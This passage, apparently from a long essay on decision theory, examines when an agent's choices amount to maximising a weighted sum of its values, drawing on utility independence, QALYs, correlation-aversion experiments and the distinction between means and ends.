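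The list of values is not unique either. The shelter maximises 2·dogs + 3·cats, which equals 2·(dogs + cats) + 1·cats, so it also meets the expectation condition for the list "animals, cats". From its choices alone, we can't tell whether it values dogs and cats, or animals in general with an extra preference for cats. However, the shelter fails the condition for the list "animals, dogs", because the sum becomes 3·(dogs + cats) − 1·dogs, which gives dogs a negative weight. When the number of animals is fixed, one more dog means one fewer cat, and the shelter prefers the cat.

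### Weights that depend on the options and on beliefs

Wei Dai raised several objections to Nisan's use of the theorem. One is that an agent can always choose a Pareto optimum without maximising any fixed weighted sum, because different sets of options may require different weights.

Suppose a dog keeper and a cat keeper run the shelter together and settle each week's plan by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Without a deal, no animals find a home. In an ordinary week, the budget covers 10 dogs, 10 cats or any mixture in between, and the keepers agree on 5 dogs and 5 cats. In a week when dog food is cheap, it covers 20 dogs, 10 cats or any mixture in between, and they agree on 10 dogs and 5 cats. Both agreements are Pareto optima. But the first maximises a weighted sum of dogs and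 cats only if the two have equal weight, and the second only if a cat has twice the weight of a dog. Peitler and Schlag note that no preference satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms produces this rule's choices.

Nisan replied that the keepers should choose a policy for all weeks at once. If both kinds of week are equally likely, bargaining gives them an expected 7.5 dogs and 5 cats a week. They could instead rehome only cats in ordinary weeks and only dogs in cheap ones, which gives them 10 dogs and 5 cats. This is a Pareto improvement, and it is what the shelter with weights 2 and 3 would do. I.e., a series of choices can be Pareto optimal one by one and still be wasteful as a whole. (The all-or-nothing pattern is typical of weighted sums. Nisan recommends, with a number of caveats, that small donors give all their money to the single best charity.)

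The reply works, but it makes the recommendation depend on what the keepers believe about future weeks. Suppose they think that 90% of weeks will be ordinary. Bargaining then gives them an expected 5.5 dogs and 5 cats, while the weights 2 and 3 give them 2 dogs and 9 cats, so the dog keeper will not see the weights as an improvement. After Wei Dai and others made the general point, Nisan added a note to *A fungibility theorem*, conceding that which weighted sums improve on your present policy depends on your beliefs, and that it isn't clear whether to use your present beliefs or your earlier ones.

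Differing beliefs cause more trouble when an agent acts for several people. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies a machine that makes decisions for two owners who disagree about the world. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob assigns the reverse probabilities.

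Alice and Bob can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 27 (90% of 30), compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can't keep this agreement. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the cake if Alice has less than a third of the total weight, gives Alice the cake if she has more than two thirds, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but the robot still can't keep the agreement.

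Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must evaluate each owner's utility using that owner's beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's after the robot sees red. An observer who only watched the robot with red cakes would conclude that it gave much more weight to Alice's utility than to Bob's, and would be badly wrong about the green ones. To apply the expectation condition, the observer would also have to decide whose probabilities to use for the expected levels.

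If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Critch recovers Harsanyi's formula. The same applies to a single agent that uses one set of beliefs for all of its values. So the objection is serious for firms, governments and machines with several owners, but it doesn't undermine the derivation for such an agent.

Wei Dai also asked what the weights are for. The theorem doesn't supply them, and one way to find them is to look at all the Pareto optima, pick one that seems acceptable, and work backwards to weights that would have selected it. By then you have already made the decision, and maximising the weighted sum only repeats it. Nisan agreed that the theorem doesn't help with this computation. Another commenter answered that the weights describe trade-offs a person is already willing to make, so finding them is a problem of measurement. You could also settle the weights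 before seeing the options. For example, the two friends might weight their scores by how much each paid.

I think Wei Dai's objection has some force when the theorem is used as advice, since knowing that some weights exist gives little help to a person who can't state their trade-offs. But an observer who wants to know what an agent's choices maximise doesn't need the agent to have found the weights first, so the objection hardly affects that use of the theorem.

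### Fairness

If we drop the assumption that the agent has no preferences about how it decides, an agent that tosses a coin for the last piece of candy to be fair can meet the expectation condition and still not maximise a weighted sum.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a happiness of 2 with the candy and 1 without it, and the agent ranks options by multiplying Alice's expected happiness by Bob's. Giving the candy to either child scores 2 × 1 = 2. A coin toss gives each child an expected happiness of 1.5 and scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the agent tosses the coin. Whenever Bob's expected happiness is the same in every option, the option with the most expected happiness for Alice has the highest product, and the same is true with Alice and Bob swapped. The agent therefore meets the expectation condition. It also accepts every Pareto improvement.

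The fair-minded agent meets the condition but has no utility function, since none can rank the toss above both of its outcomes. It averages each amount across the outcomes and then multiplies the averages. The survivor who needs food and water instead multiplies the two amounts within each outcome and then takes the average, so it has a utility function but fails the condition.

Armstrong's theorem still applies to the toss, which is a Pareto optimum and maximises the sum of the children's happiness with equal weights. But giving the candy to Alice also maximises that sum. All three options have a total of 3, so an agent with these weights has no reason to toss the coin. If each child lost a crumb worth 0.01 when the coin was tossed, that agent would refuse to toss it, while the fair-minded one would still do so, because 1.49 × 1.49 is about 2.22.

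Even after checking the expectation condition thoroughly, an observer needs to run one more test before concluding that the agent maximises a weighted sum. The test is to find two options between which the agent is indifferent and offer it a coin toss between them. If the agent prefers the toss to either option, no weights will fit its choices.

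## Two ways to fail: the wrong scale and interaction

An agent can have a utility function and still fail the expectation condition in two ways. We may have measured one of its values on an unsuitable scale, which we can fix by changing the scale. Or the worth of one value may depend on the level of another, in which case changing the scales won't help. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with several aims choose between options, have worked out how to tell these cases apart.

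### Three kinds of independence

Three of their conditions matter here. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Preferential independence: the agent's ranking of certain amounts of one value does not depend on the level of the others. A patient who wants a long life in good health but a short one in agony violates it for years of life.
- Utility independence: when we hold the other values fixed for certain, the agent's ranking of lotteries over one value does not depend on where we fix them. Someone who gambles with their savings while their job is secure, and stops when it isn't, violates it for savings, even though they always want more savings.
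- Additive independence: the agent's ranking of lotteries depends only on how likely each level of each value is, and not on which levels occur together. Someone without shoes violates it if they would rather have an even chance of a full pair or nothing than an even chance of a left shoe or a right shoe.

The term "utility independence" comes from Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), and the standard textbook is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's, published in 1976. Peter Fishburn stated the additive condition in 1965. In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) call this condition "marginality" because it refers only to the marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of each value taken separately.

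Additive independence makes utility a sum f(v1) + g(v2), where f and g can be any functions. If we fix v2, g(v2) adds the same amount to every option and can't affect the choice, so additive independence implies utility independence. Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a guaranteed amount is a lottery with one outcome.

None of the three conditions requires the agent to maximise the expected level of anything, which is what the certainty and expectation conditions add:

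| | The agent may be cautious or bold about each value | The agent maximises each value's expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Only one value varies | Utility independence | Certainty condition |
| Several values may vary | Additive independence | Expectation condition |

### What the certainty condition leaves open

Consider the animal shelter again, and write x for the number of dogs it rehomes and y for the number of cats. The shelter has a utility function u and meets the certainty condition, but this time we don't assume the expectation condition. We can still work out the form of u:

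1. Fix the number of cats at y. The shelter now maximises expected dogs, so x itself is a utility function for these choices. Utility functions for the same choices can differ only in scale and zero point, so u(x, y) = A(y) + B(y)·x, where B(y) is positive.
2. Fix the number of dogs instead. By the same argument, u is a straight line in y for every x.
3. A(y) equals u(0, y), which is a straight line in y by step 2, so we can write it as a + c·y. B(y) equals u(1, y) − u(0, y). This is the difference between two straight lines, so we can write it as b + d·y.
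4. Putting these together gives u = a + b·x + c·y + d·x·y.

The number d measures the interaction. One more dog adds b + d·y to the shelter's utility, so if d is positive, dogs are worth more when there are more cats. If d is 0, u is a weighted sum and the shelter meets the expectation condition. The certainty condition only requires b + d·y and c + d·x to stay positive at every level that can occur, so d doesn't have to be 0.

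If d is not 0, we can rewrite the formula as

u = d·(x + c/d)·(y + b/d) + a constant

For example, x + y + x·y equals (x + 1)·(y + 1) − 1. An agent that meets the certainty condition for two values therefore maximises either a weighted sum of them or a product, possibly after we add a constant to each. Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *The Validity of QALYs*, credit Keeney and Raiffa with the corresponding result for utility independence, which allows a sum or a product of any functions of the two values.

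For some agents we can rule out the product without further tests. Under the certainty condition neither bracket can change sign, because more of one value would then become worse. The product of the brackets therefore stays on one side of zero, and u has either an upper or a lower limit. If things can get both better and worse without limit, d has to be 0, and the certainty condition is enough to establish the expectation condition. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) derives additive, multiplicative and "quasi-additive" forms from weaker assumptions. It similarly shows that, given these forms, if u has neither an upper nor a lower bound, either the agent's preferences over some values reverse or u is additive. The shelter can't use this shortcut, because the number of dogs it rehomes can't fall below zero.

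With three values, the same derivation gives eight terms, including one for each pair of values and one for all three, so the values can interact in more ways. We can often simplify this. Suppose someone needs food, water and warmth, and dies if any of them is zero. Miyamoto and colleagues prove that if all but one of the values have a "zero level" like this, at which the others stop mattering, then a fairly weak version of utility independence makes u a product with one factor for each value.

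### A coin toss that isolates the interaction

Tests with one value fixed for certain can't reveal d, so both values have to vary. Take two levels of each value and offer the agent these coin tosses:

- Matched: an even chance of (x, y) or (x', y').
- Crossed: an even chance of (x, y') or (x', y).

Each of the four levels appears once in both tosses, so the terms a, b·x and c·y contribute equally to both and cancel. What remains is

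expected utility of matched − expected utility of crossed = ½·d·(x − x')·(y − y')

Suppose that b is 2 and c is 3, as before, and that d is 0.1. The matched toss offers (10, 10) or (0, 0), and the crossed toss offers (10, 0) or (0, 10). Both give an expected 5 dogs and 5 cats. The matched toss has an expected utility of 30, which is half of 20 + 30 + 10, and the crossed toss has 25. The difference is 5, which matches the formula. If d were −0.1, the matched toss would fall to 20 and the shelter would choose the crossed one. Such a shelter might particularly want to avoid a year without any adoptions.

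If the agent meets the certainty condition, d is a single number, so one comparison of this kind is enough. If it is indifferent, d is 0 and u is a weighted sum. For other agents, one comparison may not be enough, because the interaction may be zero at some levels and not at others.

The test also works when the scales are badly chosen. If u is f(v1) + g(v2), the agent is indifferent between the matched and crossed tosses whatever f and g are, because f(x), f(x'), g(y) and g(y') each appear once in the expected utility of each toss. So if an agent fails the expectation condition but passes this test, only the scales are wrong.

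### When a new scale is enough

For example, suppose a student values savings and weeks of holiday, and maximises the expected value of

u = log2(savings in thousands of euros) + weeks of holiday

Each doubling of the student's savings is then worth one more week of holiday. With 2 weeks of holiday guaranteed, the student can choose between €4,000 for certain and an even chance of €1,000 or €10,000. The gamble has higher expected savings (€5,500) but lower expected utility (about 3.7, compared with 4 for the certain €4,000). The student therefore takes the €4,000 and fails the certainty condition.

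But the student passes the matching test. An even chance of €1,000 with 1 week or €8,000 with 5 weeks has the same expected utility, 4.5, as an even chance of €1,000 with 5 weeks or €8,000 with 1 week. We can therefore replace "savings" on the list with "number of times savings have doubled from €1,000". The student maximises the sum of this new value and weeks of holiday, and meets both conditions.

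We can find the new scale without knowing its formula in advance. We fix the length of the student's holiday, measure the utility of each amount of savings with gambles in the usual way, and use those utilities as the scale. This works only if we get the same scale whatever length we fix, which utility independence guarantees.

Now suppose that u = v1·v2, as with food and water. No new scales f and g can turn this product into a sum f(v1) + g(v2). If they could, the agent would have to be indifferent between every matched toss and its crossed counterpart, but their expected utilities differ by ½·(x − x')·(y − y'). A new scale changes the numbers we attach to amounts of food and water, but not the amounts the agent can win or which toss it prefers.

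An agent's values can be on the wrong scale and also interact. If u = log(v1)·v2, and v1 is always greater than 1, then using log(v1) as the first value satisfies the certainty condition, but utility is still a product of the two values. For the critic's first agent, whose survival depended almost entirely on the scarcer resource, rescaling can't satisfy even the certainty condition. Provided more of each value is always better, rescaling each value separately can satisfy the certainty condition exactly when each value is utility independent of the other, and the expectation condition exactly when additive independence holds. The commenter on *A fungibility theorem* who proposed replacing any value you are risk averse about was therefore right about agents like the student, but not about agents whose values interact.

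### Taking the logarithm of utility itself

The logarithm of u = v1·v2 is a sum, log(v1) + log(v2), but that alone does not show that the agent with this u maximises a sum.

This works for choices between certain outcomes, because log(u) rises whenever u does, but it fails for lotteries. Suppose the agent can have (4, 4) for certain or an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9). An agent that maximises expected u, where u = v1·v2, takes the gamble, because it is worth 41 on average and the certain package is worth 16. An agent that maximises expected log(u) refuses the gamble, because it is worth log(9) on average and the certain package is worth log(16). The second agent is also indifferent between this gamble and an even chance of (1, 9) or (9, 1), while the first agent prefers this gamble because the alternative is worth only 9.

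Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, we can multiply u by a positive number or add a constant without changing the preferences it represents, but we can't apply a nonlinear function such as the logarithm. So log(u) is the utility function of a different agent.

This limits what we can learn from choices that involve no risk. With three or more values, analysts often assume that the trade-offs within any group of values do not depend on the levels of the others. According to *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015), this amounts to assuming that an additive function can represent the agent's ranking of outcomes. But u may be a curved function of that sum, in which case the values still interact when the agent chooses between lotteries. The earlier choice of (5, 5) over (9, 1) and (1, 9) ruled out every weighted sum of food and water, but a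 sum of their logarithms also favours (5, 5), so we have to offer the agent lotteries to find out whether the values interact.

### Years of life and quality of life

Health is the best-studied real example. Health economists compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a weight for their quality. Full health has a weight of 1 and a state as bad as being dead has a weight of 0, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

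Miyamoto and colleagues derive the product of the two, rather than their sum, from what they call the zero-condition: if you live for zero years, it makes no difference how healthy you are during them. They think this can't be tested empirically, because "zero years in good health" and "zero years in poor health" are two names for the same thing.

We can see what follows from the formula with d. Let q be quality and t be years, so that u = a + b·q + c·t + d·q·t. At t = 0 this is a + b·q, which has to be the same for every q, so b is 0 and

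u = a + (c + d·q)·t

If d were also 0, health would never matter. So d can't be 0 for anyone who cares about their health, and their utility can't be a sum of years and quality. If we measure quality so that a state as bad as death gets 0, then c is also 0, and utility is q·t, up to scale and zero point. Miyamoto and colleagues assume even less. They show that the QALY formula holds for a person with a utility function exactly when the zero-condition holds and the person maximises expected years in every fixed state of health.

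The matching test gives the same result. Miyamoto and colleagues compare two gambles. The first offers an even chance of 1 year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health, and the second offers an even chance of 1 year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. They expect people to prefer the first. If poor health has a weight of 0.4 and excellent health a weight of 1, the first gamble is worth 12.7 expected QALYs and the second 5.5.

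Unlike a sum, a product depends on where we put the zero of each value. Adding 0.1 to every quality weight adds 0.1 QALYs for every year of life, which favours treatments that prolong life over those that improve it. This is a reason to fix the weight of death at 0. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, disputes that QALYs need this anchor. The anchor is unnecessary when two treatments lead to equally long lives, because the extra 0.1 per year cancels, but it doesn't cancel when one of them prolongs life.

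The zero-condition excludes a sum, but it doesn't establish that people's preferences fit the simple product. Doctor and colleagues (2004) report that tests of the QALY assumptions have generally given negative results. One reason is that most people are not risk neutral about years of life, but this is only a problem with the scale used for duration. In *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) used tests that remain valid when people violate expected utility theory. Their data supported treating quality and duration as separate factors, but each additional year added less utility than the one before, so we can keep the product if we replace t with a curved function of t.

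A failure of utility independence would be more serious. Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested it with 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam, who imagined living with one of two levels of back pain or rheumatism. They could accept ten years in that condition or choose a treatment that would bring either ten years in full health or immediate death. The students stated the chance of success at which the two options seemed equally good, then answered the same question for 30 years. If quality is utility independent of duration, the two answers should be the same.

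Only 23 of the 172 students (13.4%) gave the same answer both times. Bleichrodt and Johannesson also let them mark a range of chances where they found it hard to choose. Counting overlapping ranges as agreement raises the share to 18.0%. Many students marked no range, and assuming a margin of five percentage points either way for them raises the share to 75.6%.

Most of the disagreements also went in the same direction. 108 students demanded a higher chance of success for ten years than for 30, while 41 did the opposite. Students who considered the milder condition accepted, on average, about a 10% risk of immediate death to avoid ten years of pain and about a 15% risk to avoid 30 years. Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, although the questions were hypothetical and the students had little experience of such conditions. The students were more consistent when no risk was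 involved. When asked how many healthy years were as good as ten or 30 years in pain, they gave up about the same proportion of years in both cases, and the deviations had no clear direction.

Miyamoto and colleagues discuss two patterns that no curve for years can fit. In one example of the first, a patient's condition was almost intolerable, but he wanted to live for at least five more years to see his son graduate from high school. Such a patient may want more years up to the graduation and fewer after it, but in better health would want more years throughout. In the second pattern, some people refuse to give up any time for better health if they have only a short time left, but will give some up if they have longer. In both cases people's attitudes to gambles with years depend on their health, which violates utility independence.

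So the product is an approximation, probably a rough one for severe illness and short lives. But none of these findings would justify using a sum instead, because the zero-condition rules out a sum even if we choose new scales for years and quality.

### Whether people care how outcomes go together

In health, the matched toss is better because an extra year of life is worth more when its quality is higher. For many other goods, people prefer the crossed toss, a pattern economists call correlation aversion. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, trace the main results to Scott Richard's 1975 work on "multivariate risk aversion" and the present definition to Epstein and Tanny in 1980. In Richard's account, this pattern depends on the cross-derivative of u, which is how fast the worth of an extra unit of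 one good changes as the amount of the other rises. In the formula for u, the cross-derivative is d, and a negative d means correlation aversion.

In an early experiment, published in 1980, Detlof von Winterfeldt had 18 participants judge lotteries over petrol and minced beef. One lottery, for example, gave an even chance of winning both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or winning nothing. Another gave an even chance of winning only the petrol or only the beef. All but two participants showed clear correlation aversion, but the sample was tiny and it seems that only some of the choices had real consequences.

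In 2009, Andersen and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 413 people selected to represent Denmark's adult population. The two goods were payments on two dates between two weeks and a year apart. One option paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other, with chance deciding which came first. The other option paid either the large amount on both dates or the small amount on both. In one version the amounts were 3,850 and 100 kroner. Each participant made 40 such choices with varying probabilities. When the probability was one half, the choice was exactly the matching test.

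The participants also made choices that measured their caution about a single payment and their impatience, because both affect how people value payments over time. Andersen and colleagues then estimated a model where u is a curved function of a discounted sum. The parameter η measures the curvature, and u is just the sum when η is 0. They estimated η at 0.32, significantly different from 0. It was higher for women and for younger people. In the model's predictions, only about 5% of the sample were neutral about correlation or liked it.

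The effect was also large in money terms. People facing an even chance of 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both would give up an estimated 1,522 kroner in expected payment to avoid the risk. This risk premium would have been 910 kroner with η at 0, so correlation aversion accounts for the remaining 612.

This is good evidence against a sum, but it is less clear that the two payments interact in any deep sense. The crossed option always pays 3,950 kroner in total, while the matched option pays either 7,700 or 200. Anyone who can save or borrow and is cautious about their total income will prefer the crossed option. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants couldn't freely move money between the dates through financial markets, but people who keep some cash at home can partly do this themselves. If we list "money now" and "money later" as two values, this caution appears as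 an interaction that no change of scale can remove. If we list only "total money", it is a problem of scale that a logarithm or something similar will fix. Whether the sum fails because of scale or interaction therefore depends on which values we list.

Correlation aversion also matters when a bad year makes further bad years more likely. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, argues that it is the main driver of results in many economic models with this feature, including models of asset prices, climate policy and taxation.

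Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured these attitudes without assuming a particular formula for u. They found correlation aversion on average, both when good outcomes on the two dates tended to occur together and when they tended to exclude each other, but individuals varied widely. According to the published version (2024), many participants did not respond to correlation, and most violated expected utility because their attitude to positive correlation differed from their attitude to negative correlation.

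To see why this is a violation, suppose a separate coin decides the payment on each date. Each of the four combinations then has probability one quarter. Tossing a coin to choose between the matched toss and the crossed toss would give the same probabilities, so for any agent with a utility function, the separate coins must be worth exactly the average of the two. Moving from separate coins to the matched toss must therefore lower the value to the agent by as much as moving to the crossed toss raises it. Most participants did not behave this way, so no value of d can describe their choices. Before estimating d for a real person, an observer should also offer separate coins and check that the person ranks them between the other two.

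## Which other things are held equal: water and survival, own and total happiness

In the Danish experiment, whether the two payments interacted depended partly on whether our list of values contained "money now" and "money later" or only "total money". More basically, the list determines which other things we hold equal, so an agent can want more of something under one list and be indifferent to it, or even avoid it, under another.

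### Water with food fixed and with survival fixed

The survivor cares only about how many days it lives, which is its food times its water. If we offer it 3 units of food with either 3 or 4 units of water, it takes 4, because it will live for 12 days instead of 9. If we instead offer it 6 units of food with 2 of water, 4 with 3, or 3 with 4, it doesn't mind which it gets, because it lives for 12 days in each case, even though the last option has twice as much water as the first. So the survivor prefers more water when food is held equal, but is indifferent to water when days survived are held equal.

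We can't settle the matter by listing all three values. If we fix food at 3 units and survival at 12 days, water has to be 4 units, leaving no choice to offer. As long as the survivor has some food and some water, the certainty condition for this longer list never applies, so the survivor meets it only trivially, as with the shelter that counted dogs and paws.

To vary water alone, we have to stop it from affecting survival. Suppose a hospital will keep the survivor alive for exactly 12 days, whatever it eats or drinks. The survivor is then indifferent to an extra glass of water. A human patient might still want the glass, because thirst is unpleasant.

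### Telling means from ends

The survivor wants water as a means to more days of life, which it wants as an end, for their own sake. The LessWrong post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. She has a 90% chance of living with the drug and a 30% chance without it. If her life has utility 1 and her death 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin doesn't appear in the utility function. If this person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would try just as hard to keep it away from her, and their utility function would stay the same.

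It is better to define an end as something an agent still prefers when we hold its consequences fixed than as something the agent wants whatever its consequences. The post rejects the second definition because hardly anyone would save their sister if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and yet saving her is surely an end. This case is no objection to the first definition, because the Earth survives in only one of the two options, so the consequences are not held fixed. Similarly, parents who risk their health to have a child don't thereby show that they value health only as a means. To find out, we would need to know whether they prefer being healthy to being ill when they will have the same family, the same work and so on either way.

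The rule gives the right answer for the survivor in hospital, but it can give a wrong one if we overlook a consequence. If we hold the patient's days of life equal but forget to do the same for thirst, we will conclude that the patient wants water for its own sake.

Fixing every consequence is still not enough. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, mentions a miner who values a canary as a sign that the air is safe. A live canary doesn't make the air safe, so the level of gas is not one of its consequences, and the rule allows the gas level to vary. Even if nothing further depended on the bird, the miner would prefer to find it alive, but only because that would indicate safe air, so we would have to fix the level of gas as well.

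The rule can also miss an end. Tenen describes a cyclist who values a racing bike for winning races, but also admires it for the sleek design that makes it fast. If we offer the cyclist two bikes that are equally fast and equally well designed for speed, they may not care which one they get, because we have held fixed what they admire.

We also can't tell whether an agent values something for its own sake by seeing whether it will accept a replacement, even though people tend to treat tools as replaceable and the things they love as irreplaceable. In one of Tenen's examples, Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She cares about the ring only because holding it makes her partner happy, but no other ring will do. Conversely, someone can value a pleasure for its own sake and happily swap it for another just like it.

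### Own happiness with others' happiness or the total fixed

Let h be an agent's own happiness, o the happiness of everyone else, and T the total, so T = h + o. An egoist maximises h, while an impartial agent maximises T.

If we fix others' happiness, o, at 50 and offer the agent a happiness of its own, h, of 5 or 6, the egoist and the impartial agent both choose 6. If we instead fix total happiness, T, at 56 and offer (h, o) pairs of (6, 50) and (5, 51), the egoist still chooses the h of 6, but the impartial agent is indifferent. The table adds an agent that cares about everyone but favours itself, and maximises T + k·h for some positive k.

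| Agent | o fixed, h varies | T fixed, h varies | h fixed, o varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist: maximises h | More h | More h | Indifferent |
| Impartial: maximises T | More h | Indifferent | More o |
| Favours itself: maximises T + k·h | More h | More h | More o |

We cannot tell which of these agents we are watching from its choices with o fixed. We can identify the impartial agent from choices with T fixed, but we need choices with h fixed to distinguish the other two.

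*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* discusses a philosopher who thinks everyone is an egoist. On this view, a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. If that were true, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind was the same. We could ask her to choose between a future where her son is well and one where he is ill but she never finds out. If she prefers the first, she cares about more than her own state of mind.

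A self-effacing agent, for whom k is −0.5, maximises T − 0.5·h. This equals 0.5·h + o, so the agent counts its own happiness half as much as anyone else's. With o fixed at 50, it chooses an h of 6 over 5, like all the other agents. With T fixed at 56, it chooses an h of 5, because (5, 51) scores 53.5 and (6, 50) scores 53. It therefore meets the expectation condition for the list "own, others" but fails it for the list "own, total".

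Nisan's list in *A fungibility theorem* contains both the person's own welfare and everyone's total welfare. On that list, wanting more welfare for yourself, other things equal, means wanting it when the total stays the same, so other people have to lose as much as you gain. I suspect most readers who agree that they want their own welfare, other things equal, are imagining that other people's welfare stays the same. With the total fixed, an impartial reader should answer that they don't care, which the theorem can accommodate by giving their own welfare a weight of zero. A self-effacing reader should answer no, which would require a negative weight, but the theorem allows only weights of zero or more.

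The weights also mean different things on the two lists. If k is 0.5, the agent's own happiness has a weight of 0.5 on the list "own, total" and 1.5 on the list "own, others", because T already counts h once. An observer who sees the 0.5 might think the agent cares less about itself than about other people, when it cares one and a half times as much about its own happiness as about anyone else's. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* similarly warns that adding up the worth of every means to an end may count the same value more than once.

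The impartial agent is indifferent to its own happiness when T is fixed, but this doesn't show that it values its happiness only as a means. Its happiness is part of the total, as sugar is part of a cake (another of Tenen's examples), not a cause of it. We can also raise h with T fixed only by making other people less happy, and an agent that valued each person's happiness equally and for its own sake would be indifferent to that exchange too. Such an agent has the same utility function as one that cares about the total, so no choice will distinguish them.

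### Replacing happiness with capped happiness

The 2013 commenters meant their capped values, v1 = min(x, 10y) and v2 = min(y, 10x), for someone who thinks that their own happiness x and others' happiness y are worth little without each other. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is a Pareto improvement over (2, 2) on the list "x, y", but (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement over the coin toss on the list "v1, v2", although the options and the person's preferences are the same. The result changes because v1 and v2 cap each outcome before we take the average. If we averaged first and then applied the caps, the coin toss would still score 5 and 5.

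The example also shows a weakness in the philosopher G. E. Moore's isolation test, which Tenen mentions as another way to identify what is valuable for its own sake. A thing passes the test if it would have value existing alone in a universe. The person's own happiness is worth nothing when y is 0, and other people's happiness is worth nothing when x is 0, so neither would pass. Yet with y fixed at 2, the person wants more x, up to 20. Moore's test misses this because it holds everything else equal only at zero, where this person doesn't care about getting more of either.

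The new values give (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0) the same levels, so among people of this kind they fit only those who think either kind of happiness is worthless without the other. Someone who thinks it is worth much less alone, but still worth something, would prefer (0, 10) to universal misery, and the new values don't represent that preference.

They also have consequences for choices the commenters did not discuss. Suppose the person can have (5, 5) for certain or a coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10). All these outcomes are within the caps, so v1 and v2 equal x and y, and the toss has an expected level of 5.5 on each. Anyone who meets the expectation condition for v1 and v2 must take the toss. A person who thinks that happiness is worth little unless others share it might well prefer (5, 5).

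We could deal with this by lowering the caps from 10 to 2. The toss then scores 1.5 on each value, while (5, 5) still scores 5 on each. But if we adjust the values every time a choice doesn't fit, we will never find that the person fails the condition.

### How any agent can pass

In the extreme case, the list has only one item, the agent's utility function u. There are then no other values to hold equal, so the expectation condition covers every choice and requires only that the agent maximise the expected value of u. Any agent with a utility function does this by definition, so the resulting single-term "weighted sum" gives us no information about what the agent wants.

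A mother might die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, which won't make her happy. A philosopher who thinks that everyone is selfish replies that she still valued that choice above the others. But any agent that maximises expected utility values its chosen action most, whether it cares about its own state of mind, its son or the number of paperclips in the world. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* compares the reply to a type error in a computer program, because the philosopher confuses the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome.

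Longer lists can be just as empty. Any value v1 can be paired with a second value, u − v1. The two add up to u, so the agent maximises their sum and meets the expectation condition. For example, the survivor's list could be "food, days minus food". The packages (1, 7), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (6, 2) last 7, 8, 9 and 12 days, in each case 6 more than the units of food. The survivor picks (6, 2), which lasts longest and has the most food.

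But we could also choose the list "food, days plus food". The packages (1, 11), (2, 5), (3, 3) and (6, 1) last 11, 10, 9 and 6 days, so days and food add up to 12 in each. The survivor picks the package that lasts longest, which has the least food. Depending on the list, we can conclude that the survivor wants food or wants to avoid it. In the same way, we can conclude that anybody wants more spoons in Norway if the second item on the list is their utility minus the number of spoons.

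The test is therefore informative only if we fix the list before we look at the choices. The survivor fails the expectation condition for "food, water", and this is informative because we could not change the list afterwards.

### Preference with other things equal in logic

Logicians and computer scientists have studied the same dependence for preferences between states of affairs, such as wearing or not wearing a raincoat. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a logic of preference in 1963. One of its principles, called amplification, is that you prefer p to q only if, for every other state r in the "universe of discourse" (the set of states under discussion), you prefer p to q both when r holds and when it does not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preference Logic*, 2025). Von Wright's *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972) calls preferences of this kind holistic.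 They have to hold between any two possible worlds that differ only in the two states compared.

The principle depends on which states are under discussion. In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers red wine to white, but not if the red wine is poisonous and the white isn't. He has a holistic preference for red wine until "the red wine is poisonous" is added to those states.

The encyclopedia also notes that we can't combine amplification with the usual rule of substitution, which lets us replace a letter in a logical law with any other sentence. If we replace r with p, for example, we have to rank "p without p", which is impossible. We had the same problem when we tried to give the survivor more water while holding both its food and its days fixed.

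Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, used preferences with other things equal to say what a goal is. They were writing about planning programs, which typically divide outcomes into those that satisfy a goal and those that don't. In their definition, a statement is a goal if the agent finds its being true at least as good as its being false, whenever everything else is the same. What counts as "everything else" depends on a framing, which describes each outcome by a set of attributes and never gives two outcomes the same description. (The capped values v1 and v2 are not a framing in this sense, because they describe (10, 0) and (0, 10) in the same way.)

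Their example is someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If the attributes are "coat" and "rain", then neither wearing a coat nor going without one is a goal, since the preference depends on the weather. But we can describe the same four outcomes with other attributes:

| Outcome | Coat | Coat and no rain | No coat and no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
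| Coat, rain | Yes | No | No |
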